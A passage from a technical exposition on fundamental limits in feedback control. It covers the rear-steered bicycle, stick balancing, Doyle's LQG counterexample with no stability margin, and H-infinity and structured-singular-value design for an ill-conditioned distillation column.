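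Åström and his co-authors model the rear-steered bicycle by reversing the sign of V. The bracket becomes Vδ − a dδ/dt, so the two effects oppose each other. When the rider steers, the swing pushes the bicycle the wrong way before the curve brings it back. The plant has an unstable pole at p = √(mgh/J) and a right-half-plane zero at z = V/a.

Steering in proportion to the tilt balances the front-steered bicycle if the gain exceeds bg/V². On the rear-steered bicycle, the swing makes the same rule produce negative damping, so the bicycle falls at every gain. More elaborate controllers can stabilize it, but not always with a usable margin. For the parameters in *Lecture 7 FRTN10 Multivariable Control* (Automatic Control LTH, Lund University, 2019), p is about 2.6 rad/s and z is about 3.3 times the speed in metres per second. The last column of the table adds a delay of 0.1 seconds, the time a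 rider needs to apply a steering torque according to a motorcycle study cited by Åström and colleagues.

| Speed, m/s | z, rad/s | Peak of \|S\|, at least | Peak of \|T\| with 0.1 s delay, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 8.4 | 10.9 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 16.7 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

At 1 m/s, every stabilizing controller leaves the loop transfer function L within 0.12 of −1 at some frequency, so a small error in the model could make the bicycle fall. At about 0.8 m/s, the zero z equals the unstable pole p. If the steering grows as fast as the fall, the effect of the swing on the lean exactly cancels the effect of the curve, so the rider cannot stop the fall by steering.

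Below that speed the bound falls again, because the swing becomes the stronger of the two effects. But the controller must then be unstable itself. S equals 1 at z, changes sign at p, and approaches 1 at very large s. To get back to 1 it must change sign a second time, and only an unstable pole in the controller can cause this.

Klein, who co-wrote the bicycle paper, built a rear-steered bicycle with his students in 1986 and offered a prize to anyone who could ride it. Coller recounts the challenge in *The right way to ride the wrong bike*. Riders had to stay in the saddle with their feet on the pedals and follow a path of two 30-metre straights joined by a right-angled turn, then ride it again in the other direction. Hundreds tried, and by 2006 the prize had reached $5,000. Before autumn 2009 only one person had stayed upright, and that person could not follow the path.

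Åström estimated that the phase margin of such a bicycle could not exceed about 10°, and recommended that z/p be below 0.25 or above 4. In the Lund model this means riding slower than 0.2 m/s or faster than 3.1 m/s.

Yet at 5 m/s the bound on Ms is only 1.4, which does not explain why hundreds of people failed. One reason may be that riders start from rest and have to pass through the speed at which steering has no effect. Habit may also contribute. Coller describes a front-steered bicycle with reversed handlebars that took its owner eight months of daily practice to learn, although in theory it is no harder to stabilize than an ordinary one. Habit of this kind is unlikely to be the main obstacle on Klein's bicycle, however, because Klein let riders choose which way the handlebars worked.

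Coller eventually showed that a person of modest athletic ability can balance Klein's bicycle and control its direction. The rider goes slowly and uses the swing to stay upright. This is consistent with the theory, which rules out balance only when z = p and limits how robust the balance can be at other values.

### Balancing a stick

A stick on a hand is also an inverted pendulum. In Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, the stick stands on a cart that represents the arm, and the brain is the controller. A uniform stick behaves like a point mass at an effective length l, which is two-thirds of its actual length. Its unstable pole is

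p = √((1 + m/M)g/l),

where m is the effective mass of the stick and M that of the arm. Since m/M is usually small, p is close to √(g/l), and a shorter stick falls faster.

Leong and Doyle focus on T, which multiplies errors in visual measurements, because they consider vision the slowest part of the loop. They take a delay of 0.3 seconds as typical and compare it with an unrealistically short 0.2 seconds and a longer 0.5 seconds. The table gives exp(pτ), the minimum peak of |T|, for two sticks, using Leong and Doyle's values of M = 3.25 kg and m = 0.1 kg.

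| Actual length | p, rad/s | 0.2 s delay | 0.3 s delay | 0.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 3.2 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.375 m | 6.4 | 3.6 | 6.7 | 24 |

Shortening the stick to a quarter of its length doubles p, which squares the bound. The stick's weight matters much less than its length. Leong and Doyle calculate that for a 70 kg person balancing a 20 kg gym bar, m/M is only 0.2. This raises p by about 10%, so although the bar is tiring to hold, its weight makes it hardly more difficult to balance.

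They suggest a simple test to show that the delay lies in vision and not in the muscles. Your hand looks blurred if you shake it in front of your eyes with your head still, but sharper if you keep it still and shake your head at the same rate. The same muscles move the eyes in both cases, but in the second a fast reflex triggered by head movement directs them.

Where the person looks also matters. If the hand moves sideways, a point on the lower part of the stick first moves with the hand and then falls the other way. This is the wrong-way response of a right-half-plane zero. For a person watching a point at height l₀, the zero is at √(g/(l − l₀)). This right-half-plane zero disappears when l₀ is at least l, so looking anywhere in the top third of a uniform stick avoids it.

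With the 1.5 m stick and a delay of 0.3 seconds, watching a point 0.5 m above the hand raises the minimum peak of |T| from 2.6 to 15.8. A stick half as long, watched near the top, has a minimum of 3.9. Leong and Doyle conclude that looking too low does more harm than shortening the stick, and suggest trying this with an extendable pointer while wearing a cap that hides the pointer's upper part. At a point about 3 cm above the hand, the zero coincides with the pole, and no controller using that view alone could balance the stick.

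They compare the theory with human data only qualitatively. They say that experiments by Reeves and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues confirm that looking lower makes balancing harder, and they attribute the better performance of trained people to shorter delays. Neither comparison tests the size of the bound.

Their third comparison is with the frequency at which sticks sway. They calculate |T| for one controller and find that it peaks between 1 and 2 Hz, where sticks oscillate in experiments. This agreement is weak evidence because the controller is a constant gain of 10, and no constant gain can stabilize their model. A force proportional to position adds no damping, and the delay only makes the motion less stable.

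### The Poisson-weighted integral

The peak bounds leave open how large |S| must be if the loop also has to suppress disturbances over a range of frequencies. Freudenberg and Looze (1985), in *Right half plane poles and zeros and design tradeoffs in feedback systems*, answered such questions with integrals of ln|S| and ln|T|. For a plant with a real zero z and an unstable pole p,

(1/π) ∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| · 2z/(z² + ω²) dω = ln(|z + p|/|z − p|).

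Poisson's formula expresses the value of a suitable function at a point in the right half-plane as a weighted average of its values on the imaginary axis. Applying the formula at z to the logarithm of S(s + p)/(s − p), the function used above for the peak bound, gives this equation. Each additional unstable pole adds a similar term to the right side. If there are no unstable poles, the right side is zero.

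The weight, including the factor 1/π, integrates to 1, so the left side is a weighted average of ln|S|. The peak cannot be lower than the average, which gives the bound on Ms again. The weighting also means that a designer can no longer satisfy the integral by spreading the excess thinly over an unlimited range of frequencies, as the unweighted integral for the X-29 allowed in theory. Half the total weight lies below z, and only about 6% lies above 10z.

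Seron and colleagues use the integral to calculate the price of suppressing disturbances. If |S| is at most α up to a frequency ω₁, this range has a fraction w = (2/π) arctan(ω₁/z) of the weight, and the remaining frequencies have to make up for it:

Ms ≥ (1/α)^(w/(1 − w)) · (|z + p|/|z − p|)^(1/(1 − w)).

Suppose the rider of the rear-steered bicycle wants to halve all disturbances up to 5 rad/s. At 5 m/s, this frequency range has 19% of the weight, and the lower bound on Ms rises from 1.4 to 1.7. At 2 m/s, the zero is lower and the same range has 41% of the weight, so the bound rises from 2.3 to 6.6. Real peaks are higher because the calculation assumes that |S| jumps from α to a flat plateau.

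The tradeoff exists even if the plant is stable. Frequencies up to z carry half the weight, so if the controller halves disturbances at all of them, |S| must reach at least 2 somewhere above z. Seron and her co-authors credit Francis and Zames with recognizing this form of the waterbed effect in 1984.

The corresponding integral for T has the weight 2p/(p² + ω²) and the right side pτ + ln(|z + p|/|z − p|), or pτ if there is no zero. It applies only to unstable plants and limits how well feedback can filter out sensor noise. If the person with the 1.5 m stick and a delay of 0.3 seconds also wants |T| to be at most one half above 2 Hz, the minimum peak of |T| rises from 2.6 to 3.5.

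### Rules for bandwidth

Designers often turn these bounds into limits on the crossover frequency ωc, where |L| falls to 1. This frequency is roughly the loop's bandwidth. An unstable pole sets a minimum, since the controller must act faster than the plant diverges, while a zero or a delay sets a maximum. The table compares the rules from Automatic Control LTH with the stricter ones from Schuster (2025), in *Multivariable Robust Control*.

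| Plant has | Automatic Control LTH | Schuster |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable pole p | ωc > p | ωc > 2p |
| Right-half-plane zero z | ωc < z | ωc < z/2 |
| Delay τ | ωc < 1.6/τ | ωc < 1/τ |

The reason for the Lund rules is that each of these elements uses up 90° of phase at the given frequency, which leaves too little for a reasonable phase margin.

Schuster derives his rule for zeros from the specification that |S| stay below 1/|W|, where W = 1/2 + ωB/s. This bound makes |S| small at low frequencies and lets it reach at most 2. S must cancel W's pole at zero, which leaves WS stable. Since WS equals W(z) at z, the maximum modulus principle implies that W(z) = 1/2 + ωB/z cannot exceed 1, so ωB is at most z/2. A similar specification for T, with a peak of at most 2, gives the rule for unstable poles.

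For a delay τ, Schuster considers an ideal controller that reproduces every command perfectly, but τ later. Even with this controller, |S| first rises above 1 at a frequency of about 1.05/τ. On a stable plant, the smallest possible integral of the squared error after a step command is τ for a delay τ and 2/z for a zero at z. By this measure, a zero at z limits performance as much as a delay of 2/z.

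If the plant has both kinds of limit, the minimum must lie below the maximum. Schuster's rules then require z > 4p, which for the Lund bicycle again means a speed above 3.1 m/s. They also require pτ < 0.5, which the 1.5 m stick fails because its pτ is 0.95 with a delay of 0.3 seconds. The Lund rules allow pτ up to about 1.6, or a stick as short as about 0.55 m. The two sets of rules differ because they reflect how much robustness a designer wants, whereas the peak bounds follow from the model alone.

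### Changing the plant

No controller can get around these bounds, so a designer who cannot accept them has to change the plant. Schuster's options include moving the sensors or actuators, adding new ones, and altering the equipment. A plant's poles depend on its dynamics, but its zeros also depend on what the sensors measure and where the actuators act. Åström and colleagues point out that the zeros disappear if the sensors measure all the plant's states.

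Schuster's example is a rod of mass m on a cart of mass M, with m/M = 0.1. If the controller measures only the cart's position, the zero lies just below the unstable pole, and the peaks of |S| and |T| are at least 42. If it measures the position of the rod's far end, there is no zero. Seron and colleagues consider the same system with m = M, for which the bound is 5.8, although the controller they designed had much higher peaks. The bound is higher for a light rod because it barely moves the cart, so the cart's position contains little information about the rod. Seron and colleagues recommend measuring the rod's angle directly instead of searching for a better algorithm to estimate it.

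Extra sensors are less effective on the rear-steered bicycle. At 0.8 m/s, the rider could know the tilt and its rate of change perfectly and still be unable to stop the fall by steering. Near that speed, the rider would need very large steering movements. A second actuator would help, and riders can use their upper body as one, but according to the motorcycle study this takes them 0.3 seconds.

Changing the geometry can help more. The zero is at V/a, so moving the rider closer to the unsteered front wheel raises the zero's frequency. If a were 0.1 m instead of 0.3 m and p stayed the same, the bound on Ms at 2 m/s would drop from 2.3 to 1.3. A higher centre of mass also helps, because the bicycle falls more slowly, as a longer stick does.

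A redesign can even remove the unstable pole. Coller reports that De Jong ran an automated search over the 25 parameters of a detailed bicycle model and found a rear-steered design, very different from Klein's, that stays upright without active steering. De Jong then built it, and it behaved as the model predicted.

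## Doyle's 1978 counterexample: an optimal controller with no stability margin

A rear-steered bicycle is hard to balance with any controller, but a loop can also be fragile because the design method produced a bad controller for a plant that has better ones. Doyle's two-page paper *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (1978) gives an example for linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, which computes the optimal controller for a given model, cost function and noise. In the example, the optimal controller fails if the actuator is 1% stronger than in the model.

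### LQR, the Kalman filter and the separation principle

LQG control describes the plant by its state x, a list of variables that together determine how it will respond to future inputs. The model is

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + w, y = Hx + v,

where A, B and H are known matrices, w is a random disturbance and v is sensor noise. Both are white Gaussian noise, which has equal power at all frequencies. The controller should minimize the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The matrix Q sets the price of deviations from zero and R the price of control effort.

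If the sensors measure the whole state without error, the solution is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), u = −Fx. The constant gains F come from the Riccati equation, a quadratic matrix equation that computers solve easily.

Usually the sensors measure only some of the state, and with noise. The Kalman filter then computes an estimate x̂ by running a copy of the model alongside the plant and correcting it whenever its prediction of y is off:

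dx̂/dt = Ax̂ + Bu + K(y − Hx̂).

A second Riccati equation gives the gains K that minimize the mean squared error of the estimate. These gains are large if the disturbances are strong compared with the sensor noise.

The separation principle states that the optimal LQG controller is simply u = −Fx̂. The designer can compute F as if the state were known, compute K without considering the control task, and connect the two. The combination is also stable. Subtracting the filter equation from the plant equation removes Bu, so the estimation error e = x − x̂ obeys

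de/dt = (A − KH)e + w − Kv.

The control input does not affect the estimation error, and the closed-loop poles are the poles of the regulator and the filter, all of which are stable.

This made the design problem look solved. In *Control System Design*, Bernhardsson and Åström list reasons for LQG's popularity: the procedure was automatic, it handled many inputs and outputs at once, and it showed the best performance any controller could achieve. Engineers used LQG for spacecraft and aircraft, for which they often had good models.

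But Bu drops out of the error equation only if the filter uses the true B. If the actuator is m times as strong as the model assumes, a term (m − 1)Bu remains, so the controller's own actions corrupt the estimate it uses to choose them.

### The regulator's margins

By the mid-1970s, engineers who tried LQG on realistic problems were often disappointed. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, recall a classified study in which an LQG controller made a simulated Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. A study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft concluded that the designer had to modify the theoretical design with "common sense pragmatic techniques". Michael Athans, a leading proponent of LQG at MIT, worked with his students to find what was wrong.

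Their first results were encouraging. For a regulator with one input, Rudolf Kalman had shown in 1964 that the loop transfer function L = F(sI − A)⁻¹B satisfies

|1 + L(jω)|² = 1 + (a term that is never negative).

The added term is the penalty on the state's response to a sine wave at the input, divided by R. It is never negative, so Ms is at most 1, which guarantees an unlimited gain margin and a phase margin of at least 60°. The Nyquist curve of L cannot cross the real axis between −2 and 0, so the gain can fall to half its value without destabilizing the loop.

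Athans's student P. K. Wong proved in 1975 that these gain margins hold for several inputs at once. Safonov and Athans (1977), in *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators*, added the 60° phase margin and extended the result to some nonlinear and time-varying errors. Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980), in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs*, show that R must be diagonal for these margins to be guaranteed when there is more than one input. They construct a two-input regulator with a non-diagonal R that an arbitrarily small error can destabilize.

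According to Doyle's *Robust and optimal control* (1996), LQG's proponents cited the margins as signs of inherent robustness. But the proofs covered only the regulator with a fully measured state, and nobody had shown whether any margin remained when a Kalman filter estimated the state.

### Doyle's plant

Doyle's plant has two states, one input and one output:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w
dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w
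y = x₁ + v.

The disturbance w has intensity σ and the sensor noise v has intensity 1. The cost is the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u².

The transfer function from u to y is 1/(s − 1)², with two unstable poles at 1. Without noise, the output obeys d²y/dt² = 2 dy/dt − y + u. This describes a mass on a spring with negative friction, which adds energy to the motion instead of removing it. The sum x₁ + x₂ is the velocity of the mass, so the cost penalizes velocity and control effort but not displacement.

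With the full state measured, the optimal input is u = −f(x₁ + x₂), where f = 2 + √(4 + q). If the true input gain is m instead of 1, the closed-loop poles are the roots of s² + (fm − 2)s + 1, so the regulator only adds damping, and the loop is stable whenever m exceeds 2/f. For q = 60, f is 10, and the loop is stable for any input gain above one fifth of its nominal value.

The unlimited margin is less useful than it sounds because it depends on L having relative degree 1. Lehtomaki and his co-authors point out that the response of physical systems always falls faster than that at high frequency. A 0.1-second delay in this loop would reduce the highest stable gain from infinity to 1.44. Doyle wrote in 1996 that the regulator's guarantees "were of no practical value".

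Now let the controller measure only y. The control and filter problems mirror each other here, so both filter gains are d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Tu (2017) works through both Riccati equations and gives the polynomial whose roots are the closed-loop poles:

s⁴ + (d + f − 4)s³ + (df − 2d − 2f + 6)s² + (d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df)s + 1 + (1 − m)df.

Stability requires every coefficient to be positive. The last one is positive only if

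1 + (1 − m)df > 0, or m < 1 + 1/(df).

The coefficient of s is positive only if m > 1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df). Both limits on m approach 1 as d and f grow.

With q = σ = 60, both f and d are 10, and the loop becomes unstable at m = 1.01. The full stability test shows that the loop is stable only for m between about 0.93 and 1.01. If the actuator is 10% too strong, a deviation eventually doubles every 3.8 seconds.

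The controller itself shows what goes wrong. For these weights it is u = −C(s)y, with

C(s) = 100(2s − 1)/(s² + 18s + 101).

For slow motions, C is close to −0.99, so the controller pushes the mass in the direction of its displacement and cancels 99% of the spring's force. The remaining 1% can still bring the mass back if the model is exact, but an actuator more than 1% too strong overcomes the spring. The cost function gives no weight to displacement, so it does not directly penalize this loss of stiffness.

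In terms of sensitivity, L is −100/101 at zero frequency, which makes |S| equal to 101 there, far above the usual limit of 2.

### What the example proves

LQG control does not guarantee even a small fixed gain margin for every loop. The abstract of Doyle's note reads in full: "There are none." For any proposed margin, Doyle can choose q and σ large enough to make the true margin smaller.

In this example, lowering the penalty on control effort or assuming stronger disturbances makes the loop more fragile, although engineers had often made these changes to improve a loop. Even with smaller weights, f and d stay above 4, so the highest stable gain stays below 1.0625.

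The example does not show that LQG controllers are generally fragile. Lehtomaki and colleagues call it extreme and note that some LQG loops have better margins than the corresponding regulator with full measurements. But they also show a published design with a phase margin below 10° and warn that a poor margin may not show up in simulated responses. Doyle says that stable plants without right-half-plane zeros can have vanishing margins too, though his note gives no example.

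Ursu and Toader argue that the lack of a guaranteed margin cannot discredit optimal synthesis as a whole. Their view is compatible with Doyle's own conclusion in 1978 that LQG designers have to check the margins of each design, as classical designers had always done.

The limits in the previous two sections do not explain this fragility. Doyle's plant has no delay and no right-half-plane zero, so the peak bounds for S and T do not force either peak above 1. Bode's integral requires an excess area of 2π for the two poles. With the 40 rad/s of available bandwidth that Stein assumed for the X-29, this would raise the minimum Ms to only about 1.17, while the optimal controller's peak is at least 101.

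Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, a study of how fragility increases the data needed to learn a controller. Robust design methods can mitigate the problem Doyle found, but some plants, including some with unstable zeros, lack robustness under any controller.

### Loop transfer recovery

Doyle ended his note by suggesting that designers add fictitious noise when they compute the filter, giving up some of its optimality. Doyle and Stein (1979), in *Robustness with observers*, developed this into a procedure, known as loop transfer recovery, that brings the loop transfer function as close as desired to that of the regulator with full measurements.

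The designer keeps the regulator gains but computes the filter as if extra white noise of intensity ρ entered the plant through the same input as u. A larger ρ makes the filter rely less on its prediction of the input's effect and more on the measurements. Increasing σ does not have this effect in Doyle's example, because w always enters both states equally.

The table shows the results of applying the procedure to Doyle's plant with q = σ = 60. The nominal cost is the average cost when the model is exact and the fictitious noise is absent.

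| Fictitious noise ρ | Stable gain factors | Nominal cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 to 1.01 | 8,000 |
| 125 | 0.72 to 1.10 | 13,800 |
| 69,000 | 0.33 to 2.0 | 240,000 |

Tolerating a 10% increase in gain raises the nominal cost by about 70%, and tolerating a doubling multiplies it by 30. As ρ grows, the controller approaches 10s, so it differentiates the measured position to obtain the velocity that the regulator needs. Differentiation amplifies fast sensor noise, which accounts for about 85% of the cost in the last row. The fragility is avoidable, but avoiding it with this procedure and a sensor this noisy greatly increases the nominal cost. Other designs might achieve the same margins at a lower cost.

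Loop transfer recovery does not work for plants with right-half-plane zeros. To reproduce the regulator's loop, the controller has to approach the regulator's loop transfer function divided by the plant's transfer function. Each right-half-plane zero of the plant would then become a pole of the controller, and this cancellation would make the closed loop internally unstable.

No other procedure can fully recover the regulator's margins for an unstable plant of this kind. The regulator's Ms is at most 1, but the lower bound on Ms for a plant with an unstable pole and a zero is always higher. For the rear-steered bicycle at 2 m/s, the bound is 2.3, so a rider who sensed only the tilt could not achieve a lower Ms with any filter.

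Lehtomaki and colleagues describe two restrictions that apply even where recovery works. First, the procedure restores the margins for errors at the plant's input, and a mirror-image version by Huibert Kwakernaak restores the filter's margins for errors at the plant's output, but neither necessarily protects both places. Second, the margins are inadequate if high gains extend the loop's bandwidth to frequencies where the plant's phase is completely unknown. The designer cannot learn where those frequencies begin by adding fictitious noise, whereas worst-case design methods include a bound on the model error in the optimization.

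## A distillation column: H-infinity design, the structured singular value and conservatism

H-infinity design minimizes the worst case over a stated range of model errors. *Robust Control of Ill-Conditioned Plants* (Skogestad, Morari and Doyle, 1988) applied it to a distillation column with two actuators, each of which may be off by 20%, which is enough to ruin the performance of a controller that looks perfect on the nominal model.

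### Strong and weak directions

A distillation column separates a mixture of two liquids, one of which (the light component) evaporates more easily. In this column, a half-and-half mixture enters in the middle. Vapour rises through the column while liquid runs down, and the light component collects at the top. The top product should be 99% light component and the bottom product 1%. A controller can adjust the reflux, which is condensed liquid returned to the top, and the boilup, which is vapour produced by heating the bottom.

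Let u₁ and u₂ be changes in reflux and boilup, and let y₁ and y₂ be the resulting changes in the fraction of the light component at the top and at the bottom. With time in minutes, the model is

y₁ = (0.878u₁ − 0.864u₂)/(75s + 1)
y₂ = (1.082u₁ − 1.096u₂)/(75s + 1).

This plant has no unstable pole, right-half-plane zero or delay, so the peak bounds for bicycles and sticks do not restrict it. It is difficult to control because its gain depends on the direction of the input. If reflux rises and boilup falls by the same amount, their effects add up, and the steady-state gain is 1.97. If both rise together, their effects almost cancel, and the gain is only 0.0139. These are the plant's largest and smallest singular values. Their ratio, the condition number, is 141.7, which is high enough for engineers to call the plant ill-conditioned.

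The strong direction changes how much liquid leaves at the top and how much at the bottom. The feed contains a fixed amount of the light component, so the flow of top product has to match that amount closely, and any mismatch spoils both products. The weak direction changes only the circulation inside the column. A large increase in circulation makes both products only slightly purer.

### A controller that inverts the model

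The obvious remedy is a controller that cancels the directionality, C = (0.7/s)G⁻¹, where G is the matrix of transfer functions above. The loop transfer function is then 0.7/s in each channel, and neither channel affects the other. Both compositions follow their set points with a time constant of 1.4 minutes, and Ms is 1.

Suppose the operator wants y₁ to rise by one unit and y₂ to stay at zero. According to the model, this takes u₁ = 39.9 and u₂ = 39.4, a large move in the weak direction. If the reflux valve delivers 20% more change than the controller asks for and the boilup 20% less, the actual changes are 47.9 and 31.5. The difference between them, which acts in the strong direction, grows from 0.5 to 16.4. If the inputs stayed there, y₁ would settle at 14.8 and y₂ at 17.3.

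Feedback does correct the inputs, but not soon enough. With these errors the response is

y₁ = 1 + 34.1 exp(−0.56t) − 35.1 exp(−0.84t)
y₂ = 43.2[exp(−0.56t) − exp(−0.84t)].

After about a minute and a half, y₁ reaches 5.8 and y₂ reaches 6.4. Skogestad and colleagues found peaks of about 6 in their simulations. If the operator raised the top set point from 0.990 to 0.991, the top product would briefly reach 0.996, and the light component in the bottom product would rise from 1% to 1.6%. The peak of the sensitivity function, taken over all directions, rises from 1 to about 14.

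The loop is stable because both exponentials decay, and Morari and Kraus (2005) point out in *Regelsysteme II* that it remains stable for any positive actuator gains. If both actuators are 20% too strong, the response is just 20% faster. The damage comes from errors of opposite sign, so an engineer who varied one actuator at a time, or checked only for stability, could underestimate the damage.

Opposite errors do cause instability in another of Morari and Kraus's examples, a spinning satellite controlled with two inputs. With either loop closed, the other has an unlimited gain margin and a phase margin of 90°. But if one actuator is 10% too strong and the other 10% too weak, the closed-loop system is unstable.

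A simpler controller for the column uses two separate loops, one adjusting the reflux to control the top composition and the other adjusting the boilup to control the bottom composition. Actuator errors hardly affect it because it never makes large moves in a particular direction. However, it barely compensates for the plant's directionality. With the gain that Skogestad and colleagues chose, it corrects deviations with a time constant of 0.2 minutes in the strong direction and 30 minutes in the weak direction.

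### Minimizing the worst case

Zames set out the basis of H-infinity design in *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity* (1981). He objected that LQG and related methods assume the designer knows the spectrum of the disturbance, when often only an upper bound is known. In audio equipment, for example, the disturbance may be any narrow-band signal between 20 and 20,000 Hz. He also found LQG's quadratic measure of size awkward for studying model errors, because two systems can each be small by this measure and still be large when connected in series. The H-infinity norm avoids this problem because the norm of a series connection is never larger than the product of the two systems' norms.

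To search over controllers, Zames replaced the controller C by Q = C/(1 + PC). For a stable plant P, every stable Q gives an internally stable loop, and every stabilizing controller corresponds to some stable Q. The sensitivity S = 1 − PQ is a much simpler function of Q than of C, and the designer can minimize it over stable Q without checking the loop's stability separately.

Minimizing the unweighted peak of |S| would be pointless, however. The loop's response vanishes at high frequencies, so |S| approaches 1 there, and its peak cannot be lower than 1, which is its value without feedback. Restricting the problem to a band of frequencies does not help either. Zames showed that the best achievable peak within a band is either 1 or arbitrarily close to 0, and that bringing it close to 0 usually causes unlimited amplification at other frequencies. He therefore minimized ‖WS‖∞, where W is a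 weight that is large at the frequencies where disturbances matter most.

For a stable plant with one right-half-plane zero z, S(z) = 1, so ‖WS‖∞ is at least |W(z)|. Controllers can come arbitrarily close to this bound, and the optimal sensitivity makes |WS| equal to it at all frequencies. For the weight W = 0.5 + 0.05/s and a zero at 0.2, the minimum is 0.75 and the optimal sensitivity is S = 1.5s/(s + 0.1). The loop almost eliminates slow disturbances but amplifies fast ones by 50%.

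With this solution, the magnitude of T = 1 − S stays at 0.5 however high the frequency, so a relative model error above 200% at any high frequency can destabilize the loop. Zames warned that such optimal filters are very sensitive to plant errors and practical only with accurate models.

Mixed-sensitivity design deals with this by limiting several transfer functions at once. In the version that Morari and Kraus describe, the computer looks for the stabilizing controller that minimizes the H-infinity norm γ of a stack of three:

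- W₁S, for disturbance rejection;
- W₂T, for tolerance of model errors and sensor noise;
- W₃CS, for the size of the control inputs.

Solving two Riccati equations determines whether a controller can achieve a trial value of γ, and the computer repeats this with different values to narrow down the smallest γ. If γ is below 1, the controller meets all three specifications, but a controller can also meet them with γ above 1. In a loop with one input and one output, the norm is based on the square root of the sum of the three squared magnitudes, so γ can be as high as 1.7 even when each magnitude is below 1.

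### What the weights specify

For the column, Skogestad and colleagues used two weights. The performance weight 0.5 + 0.05/s requires zero steady-state error, limits disturbance amplification to a factor of 2, and allows a time constant of up to 20 minutes. The error weight 0.2(5s + 1)/(0.5s + 1) allows actuator errors of 20% for slow changes, 100% at about 1 rad/min and 200% for very fast changes. It also covers a neglected delay of about a minute.

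Weights determine which compromise the optimization selects, but they do not change what is possible. If a designer asks for more than Bode's integral permits, the computer returns a γ above 1. Suppose that |S| is close to 1 above the available bandwidth Ωa. At lower frequencies |S| is at most γ/|W₁|, and inserting this into the integral gives

ln γ ≥ (1/Ωa)[πp + ∫₀^Ωa ln|W₁(jω)| dω].

For the X-29, Stein's shape for |S| needed a plateau of 1.73. A weight that specifies the same shape with a plateau of 1.5 therefore gives a γ of at least 1.15.

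An unstable pole tightens the limit that a zero places on the weight. For a plant with both, Schuster gives the lower bound ‖W₁S‖∞ ≥ |W₁(z)| · |z + p|/|z − p|. With the weight W₁ = 1/2 + ωB/s, the zero alone would limit ωB to 8.3 rad/s for the rear-steered bicycle at 5 m/s. The unstable pole lowers this limit to just under 4 rad/s.

### The structured singular value

The small-gain test treats all the errors in a system as one block Δ that may connect any of its inputs to any of its outputs. The column's two valves are separate devices, so an error in one does not change the flow through the other. Δ is therefore a diagonal matrix, with one error for each valve and zeros elsewhere. Because the small-gain test ignores this structure, it can be conservative.

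The structured singular value μ takes the structure of the errors into account. At a given frequency, the errors Δ feed back on themselves through a matrix M, and the loop is on the verge of instability when det(I − MΔ) = 0. μ(M) is 1 divided by the size of the smallest Δ of the permitted structure that makes this determinant zero, where size means the largest singular value. If no permitted Δ does this, μ(M) is 0. A stable nominal loop remains stable for all permitted errors up to size 1 exactly when μ(M) < 1 at every frequency.

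Morari and Kraus illustrate the definition with the matrix

M = [2, 2; −1, −1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. If Δ can be any matrix, the smallest one that makes the determinant zero has size 0.316, so μ is 3.16, the largest singular value of M. If Δ is diagonal with entries δ₁ and δ₂, the determinant is 1 − 2δ₁ + δ₂. It reaches zero when δ₁ = 1/3 and δ₂ = −1/3, and no smaller pair will do, so μ is 3.

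The difference is small here but can be very large. For M = [0.5, 100; 0, 0.5], the largest singular value is about 100, so the unstructured test would allow errors of only 1%. With diagonal errors, the determinant is (1 − 0.5δ₁)(1 − 0.5δ₂), which stays positive until one of the errors reaches 200%. The entry of 100 is harmless because the second error affects the first channel but there is no path back to the second.

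### Computing μ

The definition of μ does not provide a practical way to compute it. Skogestad and colleagues wrote that the minimization in the definition did not appear easy to solve, and software uses bounds on μ instead.

The upper bound uses a change of units. Multiplying the second channel's signals by a number d on their way into Δ and dividing by d on their way out leaves a diagonal Δ unchanged, so it cannot affect stability. But it changes M into DMD⁻¹, with D = diag(1, d), and this matrix may have a smaller largest singular value. In the first example,

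DMD⁻¹ = [2, 2/d; −d, −1],

and its largest singular value is √(5 + d² + 4/d²). This is 3.16 at d = 1 and falls to 3 at d = √2, which is exactly μ. In the second example, a large d shrinks the entry of 100 and brings the bound as close as desired to the true value of 0.5.

For complex errors, the best scaling gives μ exactly if Δ has at most three blocks. With four or more, it gives an upper bound, and Skogestad and colleagues could cite only numerical evidence that this bound is close to μ. The corresponding lower bound is exact in principle, but computing it is a non-convex problem, so a search can stop at a local optimum.

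The value of μ also depends on whether the errors are real or complex numbers. A complex error can shift the phase of a signal by any angle, while an error in a constant gain or a physical parameter is a real number. If M is the single number j, the complex error −j makes 1 − MΔ zero, so μ is 1. No real error makes it zero, so μ is 0 for real errors. Treating a real error as complex is safe but can be very conservative.

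But when errors are real, μ can be very sensitive to phase. For a single number M, the real μ equals |M| if M is real and 0 otherwise. If M = 1, the slightest phase shift changes μ from 1 to 0, so a low μ may depend on a phase that nobody knows precisely. Skogestad and colleagues treated errors in the column's time constants as complex for computational convenience, although time constants are real numbers.

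### Performance as a stability test

The inverting controller already achieves robust stability, so a useful test for the column must cover robust performance. The performance specification requires the gain from disturbances to weighted errors to stay below 1. By the small-gain argument, this is equivalent to requiring the system to remain stable when a fictitious block of size up to 1 feeds the weighted errors back as disturbances. Robust performance is therefore equivalent to robust stability with this extra block, and a single μ test covers both.

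With one input and one output, the μ test reduces to the condition |W₁S| + |WT| < 1 from the first section. The matrix M in the test has WT and W₁S on its diagonal, and its other two entries are WCS and W₁PS, up to sign. Since T = PCS, the determinant of M is zero, so det(I − MΔ) = 1 − WTδ₁ − W₁Sδ₂, again up to signs. The smallest errors that make this expression zero have size 1/(|WT| + |W₁S|), so μ is |WT| + |W₁S|. A loop that keeps each magnitude below one half therefore achieves robust performance.

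With several channels, the off-diagonal entries can be much larger. The column's inverting controller contains G⁻¹, which has a gain of 1/0.0139, or 72, in the plant's weak direction, while the plant has a gain of 1.97 in its strong direction. An actuator error connects the two directions, so a disturbance can pass through both gains in succession. Their product is the condition number, 142.

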